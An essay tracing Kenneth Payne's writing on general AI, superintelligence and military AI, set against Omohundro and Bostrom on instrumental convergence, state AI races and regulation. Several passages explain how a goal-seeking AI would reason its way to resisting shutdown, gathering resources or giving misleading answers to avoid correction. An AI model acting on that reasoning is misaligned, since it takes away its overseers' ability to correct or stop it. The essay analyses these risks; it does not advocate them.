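# Kenneth Payne on general AI, superintelligence and existential risk

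## 2016–2018: would a general AI have aims of its own?

Kenneth Payne is Professor of Strategy at King's College London. His field is political psychology, and he studies how human minds make decisions about war. King's lists books on the Vietnam War and the evolution of strategy, along with advice to the British and American governments. Both his parents served in the Royal Air Force, he told the Carnegie Council (2021), and he left academia near the end of his doctorate to become a journalist. He later went back to write about strategy. His interest in AI was a "serendipitous accident" that followed from asking how warfare had shaped human intelligence.

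General AI (or AGI, artificial general intelligence) means AI that can handle the full range of cognitive tasks humans can, while narrow AI does one kind of task. Superintelligence is AI that surpasses humans in all areas. Alignment means making an AI system's aims and conduct match what people intend. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

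The worry that connects these terms is roughly that people build a general AI, it grows into a superintelligence, its aims turn out to differ from ours, and by then nobody can stop it. Between 2016 and 2018, Payne worked on one part of this worry, the question of where a machine would get any aims. He drew his answer from a theory about where humans got theirs.

### Strategy as psychology

Payne means strategy in the military sense, "the purposeful use of violence for political ends", a definition that the critic T. Greer quotes in a review for The Strategy Bridge. In a seminar that Oxford Talks lists for 1 November 2016, Payne illustrated his approach with a game in which two chimpanzees sit back to back and each picks a shape. One wins if the shapes match, the other if they differ. Chimpanzees come very close to the mathematically best way of playing, and adjust fast when the experimenters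 change the rewards. Humans do worse, though Payne did not conclude that chimpanzees are the better strategists. The chimpanzees respond to the rewards, while the humans try to guess what the opponent is thinking, which hinders them in so simple a game. They rely on theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want and intend, because that is how humans do strategy.

Payne traces the evolution of human strategic thinking to the advantage of numbers in fighting. Frederick Lanchester worked out in 1916 that when a whole side can concentrate on the same enemy, its fighting power grows with the square of its size, so 300 fighters have nine times the strength of 100. In a series of duels, they would have only three times the strength. On Payne's account, early humans fought mostly by raid and ambush, where they could benefit from concentrating their forces. Bigger groups therefore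 won, but living in them meant cooperating with people who were not close relatives, keeping track of who could be trusted and guessing what outsiders were up to. In Payne's view, this pressure produced human strategists with language, theory of mind and the capacity to plan for an imagined future.

In *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), an article for the journal *Survival*, Payne stated his premise as "Strategy is psychology" and observed that an AI "is not an embodied and intensely social animal". It follows that nearly everything military historians call a revolution, including writing, gunpowder and even nuclear weapons, changed what people could do to each other but not the kind of mind that made the decisions. AI would change that, because a machine that made strategy would be the first strategist without a body, a childhood or a reputation to protect.

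### AlphaGo and creativity

Payne had already tried out the argument in May 2016, in two linked posts for the blog Defence in Depth. He was writing a book that ended with the question of whether AI would be good at strategy, and his short answer was yes, but not any time soon. He saw two obstacles, creativity and motivation, and wrote a post on each.

The first, *Strategy, creativity and artificial intelligence*, discusses AlphaGo, the program from Google's AI company DeepMind that had just beaten a champion at the board game Go. Some of AlphaGo's moves had startled expert onlookers, and people spoke of its intuition. Payne thought they were mistaken. When we see a move we did not expect and cannot explain, we imagine that it came from the sort of thinking that would have led a human there. By his account, AlphaGo was calculating. It had trained by playing itself a great many times and learning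 from the results, and it used a probabilistic method to cut the huge number of possible moves down to the few worth examining. This works because Go allows very few *types* of move, even though it has an astronomical number of positions.

In Payne's account, creativity requires imagination to make unexpected connections and a conscious mind to judge what they mean in context. Robert Louis Stevenson credited his stories to an inner mind that worked while he slept. Payne accepts that the unconscious plays a role but says it is not enough without reflection.

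Payne then considers whether artificial neural networks escape the objection raised by the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment about a system that translates Chinese by following rules for handling symbols, without understanding them. Instead of following such rules, AlphaGo used a neural network, which learns by adjusting connections, loosely as a brain does. Payne thinks the objection still applies. Brains also learn through their connections, but he argues that meaning arises at a higher level, in conscious experience. He compares this to a phase transition, in which something qualitatively different emerges from the network and then feeds back into it.

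Payne thinks general AI will come eventually. He calls himself a functionalist, someone who thinks that a mind depends on how a system is organised and what it does, whatever it is made of. He sides with the neuroscientists Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch, who think consciousness can arise in any sufficiently complex and integrated system, against Antonio Damasio, who thinks the biology of the brain matters in itself. Even if Damasio is right, Payne adds, engineers might one day build artificial networks out of biological material. In 2016, general AI still looked far off to him. DeepMind had recently shown a program finding its way through a maze like a rat after a reward, which he thought was phenomenal but still a very long way from handling conflict between human groups. He expected the nearer military effects to come from narrow AI in logistics, data analysis, flying and driving.

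The verdict on AlphaGo is weaker than it looks because it rests mostly on a definition. If creativity requires conscious reflection, then no unconscious program can be creative, however good or surprising its moves. For strategy, the more useful question is whether a program without consciousness could win in a messier world than Go. Payne allows that a general AI might get by on a more powerful version of AlphaGo's calculation, but he thinks it would need a new approach, since the real world is too ambiguous for probabilities and trial-and-error learning alone. A commenter under the post asked why a military machine would need consciousness, given that people with blindsight, who respond to things they have no awareness of seeing, manage parts of their environment without it.

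### What a machine would want

The second post, published on Defence in Depth the following week, is about motivation. Payne again begins with humans, whose ultimate motive is to stay alive long enough to pass on their genes. Our thinking is tied to a body that serves this end, and consciousness evolved to serve it too. Consciousness focuses attention, lets us rehearse possible futures and, above all, helps us keep up with a dense social life in which misreading others is dangerous. From this Payne derives motives that are less obviously biological: defending prestige, favouring kin and searching for meaning. He suspects the search for meaning is the main everyday driver of human conduct.

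Payne imagines two ways of building a general AI. Engineers could copy human functions one by one, with a module for emotion, another for memories of events and perhaps a workspace to imitate consciousness. He finds this unconvincing, "a kit of parts" like Frankenstein's monster, because human emotions and memories are responses to human problems. He thinks it more promising to let a system develop its own solutions to the problems its environment poses. Its motives would then grow out of its situation, as ours did, but its situation would be very different from ours. It would not inevitably die, and natural selection of genes would not have shaped it. It could process many things in parallel, so it might not need to focus its attention on one thing at a time, or need emotions to mark what is urgent. Social standing would not help it reproduce, so it would have no reason to defend its prestige.

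Payne thinks a general AI might be conscious, though not necessarily, and not in the way humans are. He expects human experience to have more in common with that of bats and bees than with that of a general AI spread across a network of hardware. Bees at least have nervous systems built from similar material and subject to similar pressures. Payne ties having aims of one's own to consciousness, so he thinks a machine without it would be an "unreflective executor" of whatever goals people gave it. If the machine were conscious, it might start to question those goals, and would reach conclusions that humans could not guess from their own experience.

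For this reason, Payne dismisses the malign machines of film. HAL in *2001* and Ava in *Ex Machina* understand people well enough to manipulate them, and they have something like a human will to live or to be free. Payne calls them projections of our own imagination. He does see a danger in "an unemotional lack of understanding and empathy" as machines carry out the task they have been given.

Payne shows fairly well that a general AI would not have *our* aims, but he does not show that it would have none. The post does not quite claim that either. In its closing paragraphs, he foresees artificial agents pursuing sometimes antagonistic ends on our behalf, "and maybe one day on their own". He has removed one reason for expecting conflict, the assumption that anything clever must be ambitious and afraid of death.

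### The book and its reviewers

*Strategy, Evolution, and War*, Payne's book, came out in June 2018. Two of its eight chapters deal with AI, the second under the title "Artificial General Intelligence Does Strategy". The fullest published account of that chapter is Aaron Cross's review in Strategic Studies Quarterly, which covers Payne's discussion of evolution, interaction and intrinsic motivation, meaning goals that a system has of its own rather than goals people have given it. According to Cross's account, a general AI would lack the survival instinct that shaped humans and would have no need to behave socially as they do. In pursuing its rewards, it would look for the perfect result, whereas humans satisfice, or settle for one that is good enough. It might surprise and disappoint its owners in the process.

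The first two points continue the second blog post. The contrast between satisficing and optimising appears in neither post, and it matters a good deal for the question of aims.

The book takes a mild view of the danger. Greer quotes Payne's expectation that the main effects will come from "AI acting in our interests" rather than from AI acting strategically against humans. Brian Hill, reviewing the book for Air University Press, likewise reports that Payne expects trouble from decisions made in a non-human way, which could happen without a rogue AI. According to Hill, Payne doubts that an AI could ever be completely autonomous, and questions whether humans are, since so much of our thinking depends on unconscious habit and chemistry. Payne also worries that a fast AI would keep pursuing a state's old goals after the state changed them mid-war, and that a state that paused to revise its AI's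 instructions would lose ground to one that did not.

Ryan Shaffer (2019) reports in *Joint Force Quarterly* that Payne's proposed remedy is to combine artificial with biological intelligence, so that a hybrid would bring human motives and rules of thumb to the decision. Payne had laid the groundwork for this idea in Oxford, where he called human versus machine a false dichotomy and cited a paralysed woman who had flown a simulated F-35 fighter by thought alone. Cross, who calls this part speculative, notes that a hybrid would still be subject to evolved human psychology. That psychology includes the touchiness about prestige and the overconfidence that Payne describes in his own work on Vietnam, so a hybrid might be easier to understand without being any safer.

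The reviewers liked the book, and most of their objections concern the half about humans. Greer finds no testable hypotheses or models, and points out that archaeologists have plenty of evidence for war in the Mesolithic but much less in the Pleistocene, when humans first evolved. Between 10 and 15 per cent of foraging societies, depending on the dataset, had no experience of war when anthropologists reached them. In Oxford Payne had relied on figures such as 1,450 violent deaths per 100,000 people in a Californian hunter-gatherer community of the 1840s, compared with 0.33 battle deaths per 100,000 worldwide in 2007. But a community from the 1840s is poor evidence about the Pleistocene. Cross regrets that all three historical case studies are Western. Greer asks whether Payne's psychology of strategy describes only Western strategy, since some of the biases he relies on may vary between cultures.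 Hill wanted more depth, and Shaffer calls the book highly speculative, warns that readers who want empirical research will be disappointed and says that it sometimes neglects ethics.

The doubts about prehistoric war hardly affect the claim about general AI. If something other than war made humans social and status-conscious, a machine would still lack that history. Greer's cultural objection is more serious. Payne judges how strange machine strategy is against a human standard, and if that standard is partly local, some of what looks like the human way of deciding may be a habit that people elsewhere do not share. The objection has a limit, though, because people in every culture have bodies and are mortal.

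None of the four reviewers raised what seems to me the most serious objection, though it had been in print for a decade.

### Self-preservation without an instinct

Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, made the objection before Payne wrote on the subject. *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and guard their goals against change. Omohundro called these tendencies drives, meaning only that they will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. His standard example, which does not refer to fear, genes or a body, is a robot whose goal is to play chess. The robot has a reason to stay on because it cannot play chess when it is switched off.

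Suppose an agent chooses whichever action is most likely to achieve its goal. Let *p* be the chance of success if the agent keeps running, and *q* the chance if someone turns it off. If *p* is greater than *q*, and resisting lowers the chance of success by less than *p* − *q*, the agent does better by resisting. The goal's content matters only insofar as it affects *p* and *q*, and *p* will be larger for most goals that take time. Comparing the chance of success with and without extra money or computing power similarly gives the agent a reason to gather resources.

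By 2016 Omohundro had heard most of the objections to his argument, including that he was anthropomorphising and that the argument holds only for evolved or emotional systems. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, posted four months before Payne's articles, he replied that it applies to anything trying to accomplish something, including companies and committees. He allowed exceptions for perverse goals, such as turning oneself off.

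The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, instrumental convergence, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The paper is a good test of Payne's argument because the two agree on so much. Bostrom also begins by warning against anthropomorphism, and says that an artificial mind need not care about reproduction, reputation or its own survival. One could build an AI whose only final goal was to count the grains of sand on an island. Bostrom even objects to the word "drive" because it suggests a felt urge, whereas people can have good reasons to do something, such as filing a tax return, without feeling a drive to do it. But unlike Payne, he concludes that an agent that places no value on survival for its own sake will, under a fairly wide range of conditions, value it as a means, because it can usually do more for its goal if it still exists.

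So the absence of a survival instinct, which is central to Payne's case, does not settle the matter. Payne partly recognised this. In the second post, he says that a general AI would have no genes to pass on but would at least be trying to perform some function, and that "that mission itself would require it to preserve its autonomy". This is Omohundro's premise, nearly word for word, but Payne uses it to suggest that such a system would have to monitor its surroundings, and that something like consciousness might grow from that. He never asks what would happen if a person threatened the system's autonomy by trying to switch it off.

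In Oxford six months later, Payne said he was not much concerned about a general AI with motives of its own. He then retold Bostrom's scenario in which people ask a machine to count a hundred paperclips. It counts them, but it can never be perfectly certain that it counted correctly, so it counts again, and eventually it takes over the resources of the universe to go on checking. Payne stressed that the machine is not trying to harm anyone. He treated the story as an example of the principal–agent problem, the difficulty of getting someone who acts on your behalf to do what you want.

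That is a fair label. Payne and Bostrom can agree that people gave the machine its final goal and that it has no malice. Payne therefore treats the case as a failure of instruction, not as a machine with aims of its own. For Bostrom this distinction hardly matters, because the machine acquires intermediate aims that nobody gave it, and those are the ones that hurt people. Omohundro, in the *AGI-08 Talk* that presented his paper, said that his chess robot would behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". Payne was right that film-makers have no good reason to give their machines human motives, but a machine without those motives could still behave as the films show.

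The book's point about satisficing weakens the milder view. Someone who wants roughly a hundred paperclips stops after counting them once or twice. A system that optimises can always use another check or a little more computing power, so it always has some reason to keep what it has. If Payne is right that general AI will not stop at a good-enough result, then one of the differences from humans that he describes removes a limit on the behaviour Omohundro and Bostrom predict.

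Payne's argument still has some force. Instrumental convergence applies to systems that pursue goals over time and can foresee how being switched off would affect those goals. AlphaGo was not such a system, because it modelled only the game of Go, which does not include being switched off. Neither Omohundro nor Bostrom showed that a general AI must be built to pursue one goal single-mindedly. Omohundro came nearest, arguing that self-improving systems would remove their own inconsistencies until they resembled the rational agents of economic theory, but this was a prediction about machines that nobody had yet built. In Bostrom's version, software that can copy itself may have little reason to preserve any one copy but strong reason to preserve its goals, so what it protects could be quite unlike an animal's life. Payne had made a similar point in 2016, when he wrote that a general AI might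 seek to preserve its agency in ways radically different from animals.

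## 2018–2021: obedient machines, misread intentions and a race between states

In his 2016 posts, Payne asked what a general AI would want. His 2018 article in *Survival* is mostly about a machine that has no wants and does what people tell it, which he thought was the more urgent problem. Payne saw "no credible, imminent prospect" of a malign machine like HAL, because the AI of the day faithfully pursued whatever reward people set for it. He worried instead about how it would pursue that reward in a war.

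He built the case on a comparison with nuclear weapons. When the American strategist Bernard Brodie heard about the atomic bomb, he apparently declared that everything he had written was obsolete. Payne thinks Brodie was wrong. He takes more seriously the political scientist Robert Jervis's argument that nuclear weapons were revolutionary because the side losing a limited war could now annihilate the winner at any moment. Payne accepts that this made leaders more cautious, but they still had to guess what the other side intended and how much risk it would bear. Some theorists hoped to replace the guesswork with game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose. But Kennedy and his advisers felt their way through the Cuban Missile Crisis in confusion and fear, and Payne thinks their emotions were not necessarily a weakness. AI could take emotion out of strategy, which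 game theory never managed to do, and Payne calls this "AI's true radicalism, and perhaps its greatest risks".

Payne writes that an unemotional strategist would have the advantage of avoiding groupthink, excessive optimism and attachment to pet theories. It would also change the balance between attack and defence. People value what they already hold above what they might gain, and they gamble more when they are losing, so defenders tend to fight hard. A machine without these tendencies would not fight harder when defending. For this reason, and because AI is fast, Payne expected it to favour the attacker, whereas nuclear weapons that can survive a first strike favour the defender.

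### Wounded prestige

Payne's main example is wounded pride. People often discover what they want from a war, and how badly, only after the fighting starts. Suppose a government orders an automated fleet to keep a strait open with as little violence as possible. The enemy then seizes a patrol boat and parades its crew on television. The government had given the boat little thought, but now it cares more about the boat than about the strait. A human admiral would feel the insult too and realise that the campaign's purpose had changed, but the automated fleet has no prestige to lose and would record only the loss of one small boat.

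Payne asks whether such a machine should serve what people wanted at the outset, what they want now, or what it predicts they will want. The choice could determine whom it attacks and how. Payne does not choose between the three, and none of them looks safe. For example, a fleet that follows its original orders may be fighting for a purpose its government has abandoned. This does little harm if the orders were cautious, but if the fleet was told to respond to every challenge in order to look resolute, it will keep responding after the government has become frightened.

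A machine that serves people's present wishes acts on anger that may have passed by morning. In an engagement that lasts seconds, people may have no present wishes to serve, because nobody in the capital has heard the news. Serving predicted wishes avoids both problems but gives the machine a great deal of freedom, because its own actions help determine what people come to want. A public that wakes up to a war may well want to win it, so an escalation that nobody asked for could still match the prediction.

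Payne thinks obedient machines could cause a disaster by misjudging what their side wants. He draws on Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, who first thought that war tends towards total violence and later observed that real wars stay limited, partly because both sides have limited aims. That limit fails if a machine misjudges those aims. Speed makes the mistake harder to correct, and Payne points to automated trading programs that have already caused drastic swings in financial markets. Having a person approve each step would slow a state down against a faster enemy. Payne connects this pressure for speed to the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to be safe make others feel less safe and arm in turn.

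Alignment researchers call a similar difficulty the problem of specifying goals. Any written goal leaves something out, and a capable system may exploit the omission. The owners of Bostrom's paperclip machine, for example, know what they want but fail to say when to stop. Payne's version is harder because his government has no settled wish to write down, so instructions that were perfect when given can be wrong two days later. It is also easier, because the government can correct its fleet if a message gets through in time, whereas Omohundro's chess robot would have a reason to block the message.

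Payne came close to this second possibility. He wrote that a machine could surprise its owners if they specified their intention poorly, or if it followed "its own subordinate motivations" while trying to fulfil that intention. The latter is the core of instrumental convergence, but Payne treated both as forms of the principal–agent problem and did not develop the second.

The label covers two problems that need different remedies. Armies and firms manage human agents largely by appealing to their interests, through pay, promotion and punishment. An obedient machine has no interests to appeal to, so its owners need a better way of telling it what they mean. A machine with subordinate aims may understand its owners perfectly and still have reason to resist correction. Payne told the Carnegie Council in 2021 that military AI should explain its actions and keep "checking back in with us", which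 is a remedy for misunderstanding. It would work on a machine with subordinate aims only if that machine had no reason to give misleading answers.

### A small lead

Two short passages in the *Survival* article treat general AI as a danger. After listing the ways an obedient machine can go wrong, Payne devotes one sentence to "the spectre, albeit distant" of a general AI with incompatible goals of its own. Near the end, he contrasts the alarm of Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk with the views of the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, who thought that progress towards general AI was faltering, though Hinton later changed his position.

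In the other passage, which is about states, Payne expects the best military AI to defeat the second best comprehensively, whereas even a crude nuclear arsenal like North Korea's can deter a stronger enemy. A small lead in AI could therefore be decisive, and it might also accelerate, perhaps towards superintelligence. In the most dangerous case, one power threatens to dominate and its rivals take great risks to prevent it. Nuclear weapons would reassure the rivals only if the leader's AI could not stop them from retaliating.

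He told the Carnegie Council how that reassurance might fail for Britain, which keeps its whole nuclear deterrent on submarines. AI is good at finding patterns in noisy data, and with better sensors it might find the submarines. Payne said he would consider adding missiles launched from aircraft or land. He saw no such danger for the United States, with its much larger and more varied arsenal.

The rivals in this scenario fear what another state will do with the machine, so it needs no aims of its own. Payne thought a less dramatic outcome was more likely, in which nobody knows whose AI is better and states bluff and miscalculate. In the interview he responded to Paul Scharre, author of *Army of None*, who says that AI is more like electricity than a weapon and that "arms race" is the wrong term. Payne agreed that AI is a general-purpose technology, but he thought its large and uncertain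 effect on fighting power was enough to start a race, and that one had already begun.

Seven years after the *Survival* article, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) based a policy on rivals' risky reactions. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt a former chief executive of Google and Alexandr Wang the founder of the data company Scale AI. They reason that a state racing towards superintelligence will either lose control of it, which endangers everyone, or keep control and be able to dominate everyone else. In both cases its rivals have a reason to stop it, and they have the means, from secretly sabotaging a model's training to cyberattacks and, at the extreme, strikes on data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang conclude that if every state knows this, none will dare to try.

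Hendrycks and his co-authors call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and say it already describes the position of the leading AI powers. To keep it stable, they recommend that states communicate their escalation ladders clearly, build data centres far from cities and make those centres more transparent to other states.

They share Payne's worry about the nuclear balance, and imagine AI making the ocean "transparent" or locating mobile missile launchers. They cite two precedents for the rivals' behaviour. Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

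But Hendrycks and colleagues connect two dangers that Payne's article mentions separately: a machine with its own goals and a race between states. In their account, the race gives states a reason to build such a machine before anyone can control it. States could hand AI research over to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an artificial researcher, each working at 100 times human speed, and note that even a tenfold overall gain would fit a decade of progress into a year. They think people would probably lose control of this process if it ran at full speed. They also fear that officials would accept a chance of 10% or more of this happening to avoid falling behind a rival. By comparison, before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton put the acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.

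Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang thus want every state to expect its rivals to take the desperate measures that Payne feared in 2018. Whether this expectation would calm anyone depends on how well states can see each other's progress. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that such a regime may be the default, but would be stable only if each side had enough visibility and enough capacity for sabotage. In the outcome that Payne thought more likely, states lack that visibility. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that AI projects may become so resistant to hacking and other sabotage that only missile attacks could stop them, which would be dangerously unstable.

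Payne gave a more general reason for doubt in 2021. He told the Carnegie Council that deterrence requires each side to understand what the other means, and that rapid technological change disrupts that understanding. China had once picked up an American uncrewed vehicle off its coast and returned it fairly quickly. Payne said nobody knows whether keeping such a machine would be an act of war. It is also unclear how a government would treat a ruined training run, especially if it could not tell sabotage from a fault. There is no alternative to be found in these doubts, though, and Payne expected little from arms control.

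### Rules for warbots

In *I, Warbot* (2021), Payne recommends AI for tactics but not for strategy, according to *Warbots*, Salisbury's (2021) review for War on the Rocks. Payne relies on the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, who distinguishes exploring possibilities within known rules, combining ideas in new ways, and transforming the rules. He thinks machines have great power to explore, but only appear to combine ideas and cannot transform the rules. This view is more generous than his 2016 verdict on AlphaGo, and easier to test, because it depends on what a machine can do rather than on whether it is conscious.

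In the Carnegie Council interview, recorded that November, he said that we were "a very long way" from a general AI that could have motivations of its own or use superhuman powers on our behalf. He expected humans to have a part in strategy for the rest of his life. He prefaced this forecast with "who knows" and said that he had spent much more time on human minds than on AI. The forecast combines two developments that might not arrive together. His theory of evolution gives reasons to doubt that a machine would have human-like motives, but much less reason to doubt that it could become superhumanly good at pursuing someone else's goals.

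Payne proposed rules for battlefield machines to replace the three laws of robotics in Isaac Asimov's fiction, which forbid a robot to harm people, then require it to obey them, and only then let it protect itself. The Morning Star's reviewer reports Payne's point that rules for keeping humans from harm are irrelevant to such machines. Salisbury lists Payne's replacements: a warbot should kill only those "I want it to", and as humanely as possible; it "should understand my intentions, and work creatively to achieve them"; and it should protect the humans on its side, sacrificing itself if need be, "but not at the expense of the mission".

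These rules assume an "I" who knows what it wants, which the prestige example had put in doubt. The rule about intentions states the alignment problem as an order. Payne acknowledges the tension between letting a warbot improvise and making it check that it is still doing what its commander wants. The rules omit Asimov's law of self-preservation, but the rule about sacrifice puts the mission above the lives of the people the machine protects. A capable machine that followed this ranking would have the reason Omohundro gave for keeping itself running whenever the mission depended on its survival.

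Payne told the Carnegie Council that understanding intentions would be hard because a commander can use empathy to predict how a human subordinate will behave, but not how an AI will. This puts the principal–agent problem "on steroids". Complex systems can also fail in cascades, as at Chernobyl. Enemies can deceive sensors, and in one well-known experiment researchers made a computer confidently identify a turtle as a rifle. Payne nevertheless thought that the use of AI in combat was inevitable, and that people would therefore have to make it as good as they could.

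### Humans and machines deciding together

For strategy, Payne preferred teams of humans and machines. He took his models from games and the arts, such as chess players who consult a computer before they move and a choreographer who uses an algorithm trained on hours of footage of dancers to suggest steps. *I, Warbot* explores a military version in a thought experiment that Payne calls the Universal Schelling Machine. Salisbury says it leaves him with more questions than answers. The humans might rely on the machine too much or refuse to trust it, and an enemy might calculate its risks differently because a machine was involved.

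Payne's evidence on that last question was a war game described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues for RAND, an American research organisation. As Payne recalled in the Carnegie Council interview, human players acted out a crisis in East Asia between China and the United States with its allies. They were to imagine that some mixture of people and machines made each side's decisions. Unsure how much the enemy had delegated, each side assumed that the other was more willing to let its machines escalate, and hurried to act first.

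According to RAND's summary, however, the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation, and players signalled resolve by changing how much autonomy their systems had. RAND also expects machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals of de-escalation. Slower machines would help if speed were the cause, but not if people were striking first out of suspicion, as in Payne's account. Payne hedged that account with "if I remember rightly", and both causes could have contributed. The game tested how people behave when they imagine machines, not how machines behave, and Payne said that the subject needed many more experiments.

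His preference for teams assumes that the humans contribute something valuable, such as the fear and empathy that he thinks helped Kennedy. Slovic and Lin (2026) are much less confident about that contribution. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, they argue that today's AI could cause a nuclear war while people remain nominally in charge, because it amplifies weaknesses in human judgement. One such weakness is psychic numbing, the failure of feelings to keep pace with the number of people who suffer.

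Slovic and Lin support this with a survey experiment on nearly 3,000 American adults, who read about a winnable ground war with Iran. A nuclear strike on a city could end the war sooner, with no further American troop deaths. Of those told the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, 31.6 per cent preferred it to fighting on, as did 27.6 per cent of a separate group told it would kill 2 million. When the researchers showed people both strikes side by side, support for the deadlier one fell to 5.1 per cent, but support for using one or the other rose to 40 per cent, apparently because 100,000 deaths now looked moderate. Everyone had received explicit casualty estimates, so more accurate information from an AI would not have solved the problem. Slovic and Lin expect AI to make it worse by sending leaders warnings and interpretations faster than they can absorb them.

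This complicates Payne's use of the Cuban crisis, because dread restrains leaders only if they feel it in proportion to the danger. The survey is weaker evidence about AI, because it did not involve AI and its respondents were members of the public rather than presidents in a crisis. Payne also knew that human judgement varies. He told the Carnegie Council that Curtis LeMay, the head of the US Air Force, urged Kennedy to invade Cuba and, when Kennedy asked how the Soviets would respond, said they would do nothing. In 2018 Payne had counted knowledge unbiased by human heuristics among AI's military strengths, but by 2021 he was warning that people pass their unexamined assumptions on to their machines.

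An incident in 2026 came closer to what Slovic and Lin describe. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care* (Biddle, 2026) recounts a CNN report that an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a large language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text to interpret and produce language, to write an intelligence report. According to the analyst's report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the US military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. The danger arose even though the model controlled no weapons and had no authority to act. Keeping a human in charge of the decision was not enough to prevent it; someone also had to check the report before the military acted on it.

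## 2023–2024: language models and the warnings of extinction

At the end of May 2023, Geoffrey Hinton, Sam Altman and several hundred other AI scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and listed that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published it. Hinton, whose doubts about progress Payne had cited in 2018, had recently left Google and begun warning the public. Downing Street had first acknowledged an "existential" risk only days before the statement. By October the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, was speaking of humanity "losing control of AI completely", as Heale (2023) reports in *Sunak sounds the alarm on AI*.

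Payne responded on the day of the statement with *Can regulation stop artificial intelligence wiping out humanity?*, an article for The Spectator. Eighteen months earlier, he had thought general AI was very far off. In the article, he still wrote that superintelligence "seems incredible" and that the excitement about ChatGPT might soon fade. But he called the problem real and described it as "a small, if growing risk to humanity, with potentially devastating consequences".

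He also wrote that governments had many more pressing concerns. That depends on how small the risk is, and Payne gave no figure. A one-in-a-hundred chance of extinction would be more pressing than most of what a government does, but a one-in-a-hundred-million chance might not be. He also did not explain how extinction would come about or why the risk was growing. This omission matters because in his earlier work he had argued against the idea of malign machines and expected most of the trouble to come from obedient ones.

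Payne (2025) was a little more specific two years later. In *UK's AI Technologies*, a briefing for the British defence think tank RUSI, he wrote that general AI "raises existential risks" and that recent progress had led many people to expect it sooner. He warned that one state or company might monopolise the technology, and that poorly controlled systems might escalate a conflict by accident. He had raised both dangers in his 2018 article. Neither has to kill everyone, so he seems to use "existential" more loosely than the signatories of 2023 did.

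### A nuclear agency for AI

Most of the Spectator article is about a proposal from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, that a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) should oversee work on superintelligence. Since the 1950s the IAEA has promoted the peaceful use of nuclear energy and tried to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Payne thought the comparison was unsound.

He had made part of the argument that April before the House of Lords Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee (2023). A member asked about an open letter in which some 1,000 scientists called for a six-month pause in AI development. Payne called the idea "wholly unrealistic", since people could not agree on what counts as AI research. Lord Browne of Ladyton, a former Defence Secretary, asked whether government should take control of the technology. Payne doubted that Italy's recent ban on ChatGPT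 could last. Browne objected that states had managed to control nuclear weapons. Payne answered that nuclear weapons need rare metals, centrifuges and big industrial plants, whereas anyone in Italy could get round the ban with a VPN, which disguises a user's location.

In The Spectator, Payne began by observing that everyone knows what a nuclear explosion is, but nobody has settled what superintelligence is or how it might arise. AI was already superhuman at predicting how proteins fold but remarkably poor at other things. Lawmakers have since regulated AI without settling the question, and the European Union's AI Act does not mention superintelligence. Under the Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetical operations, and they can apply the same label to models below that threshold.

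This is one of the two kinds of threshold that OpenAI had suggested, and Payne disliked both. A capability threshold requires regulators to know which capability they are looking for. Computing power is a polor criterion because plenty of harmless work needs powerful computers, laptops will eventually match today's supercomputers, and superintelligence might not need much computing at all. The European rule avoids the first of these problems by counting only the training of general-purpose models, but the other two remain. As training methods improve, a model below the threshold can match an older one above it, so officials have to keep revising the number or use their power to add models individually. The threshold is useful for deciding which models to examine, but it is a weak measure of how dangerous any of them is.

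The United States has gone further towards examining the models themselves. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Officials can then look for specific dangerous abilities, such as hacking, without deciding whether a model is superintelligent. But a check before release doesn't cover models that a company keeps for its own use. Europe may have a similar gap. Some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption covers companies' internal testing, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026).

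Payne's next reason was that private firms lead the field. Governments built the bomb and controlled the expertise and the product, but a few technology companies now outspend even the Pentagon on AI research. He thought any single government was "small beer" beside these firms, though he granted that governments can punish them, since the EU had just fined Meta €1.2 billion over its handling of user data.

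This reason has aged the worst of his five, at least for large governments. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026). The US Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June 2026 to make the AI company Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which it could not restore until 1 July. Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice, although the executive order disclaims one. Payne may still be right about Britain, his example of a government out of its depth, which was then in dispute with Meta over access to encrypted WhatsApp messages.

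Payne also thought regulators might be watching the wrong companies. A leaked memo, apparently by Google insiders, had argued that power was moving away from the big firms. In Payne's scenario, one of those firms gets part of the way to superintelligence, its model leaks, and somebody else finishes the work. Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek have since released powerful models for anyone to download, so an outsider need not wait for a leak. The scenario does require the remaining work to be cheap. If it takes a data centre as large as the one that trained the original model, the outsider must be another big company, which regulators can find.

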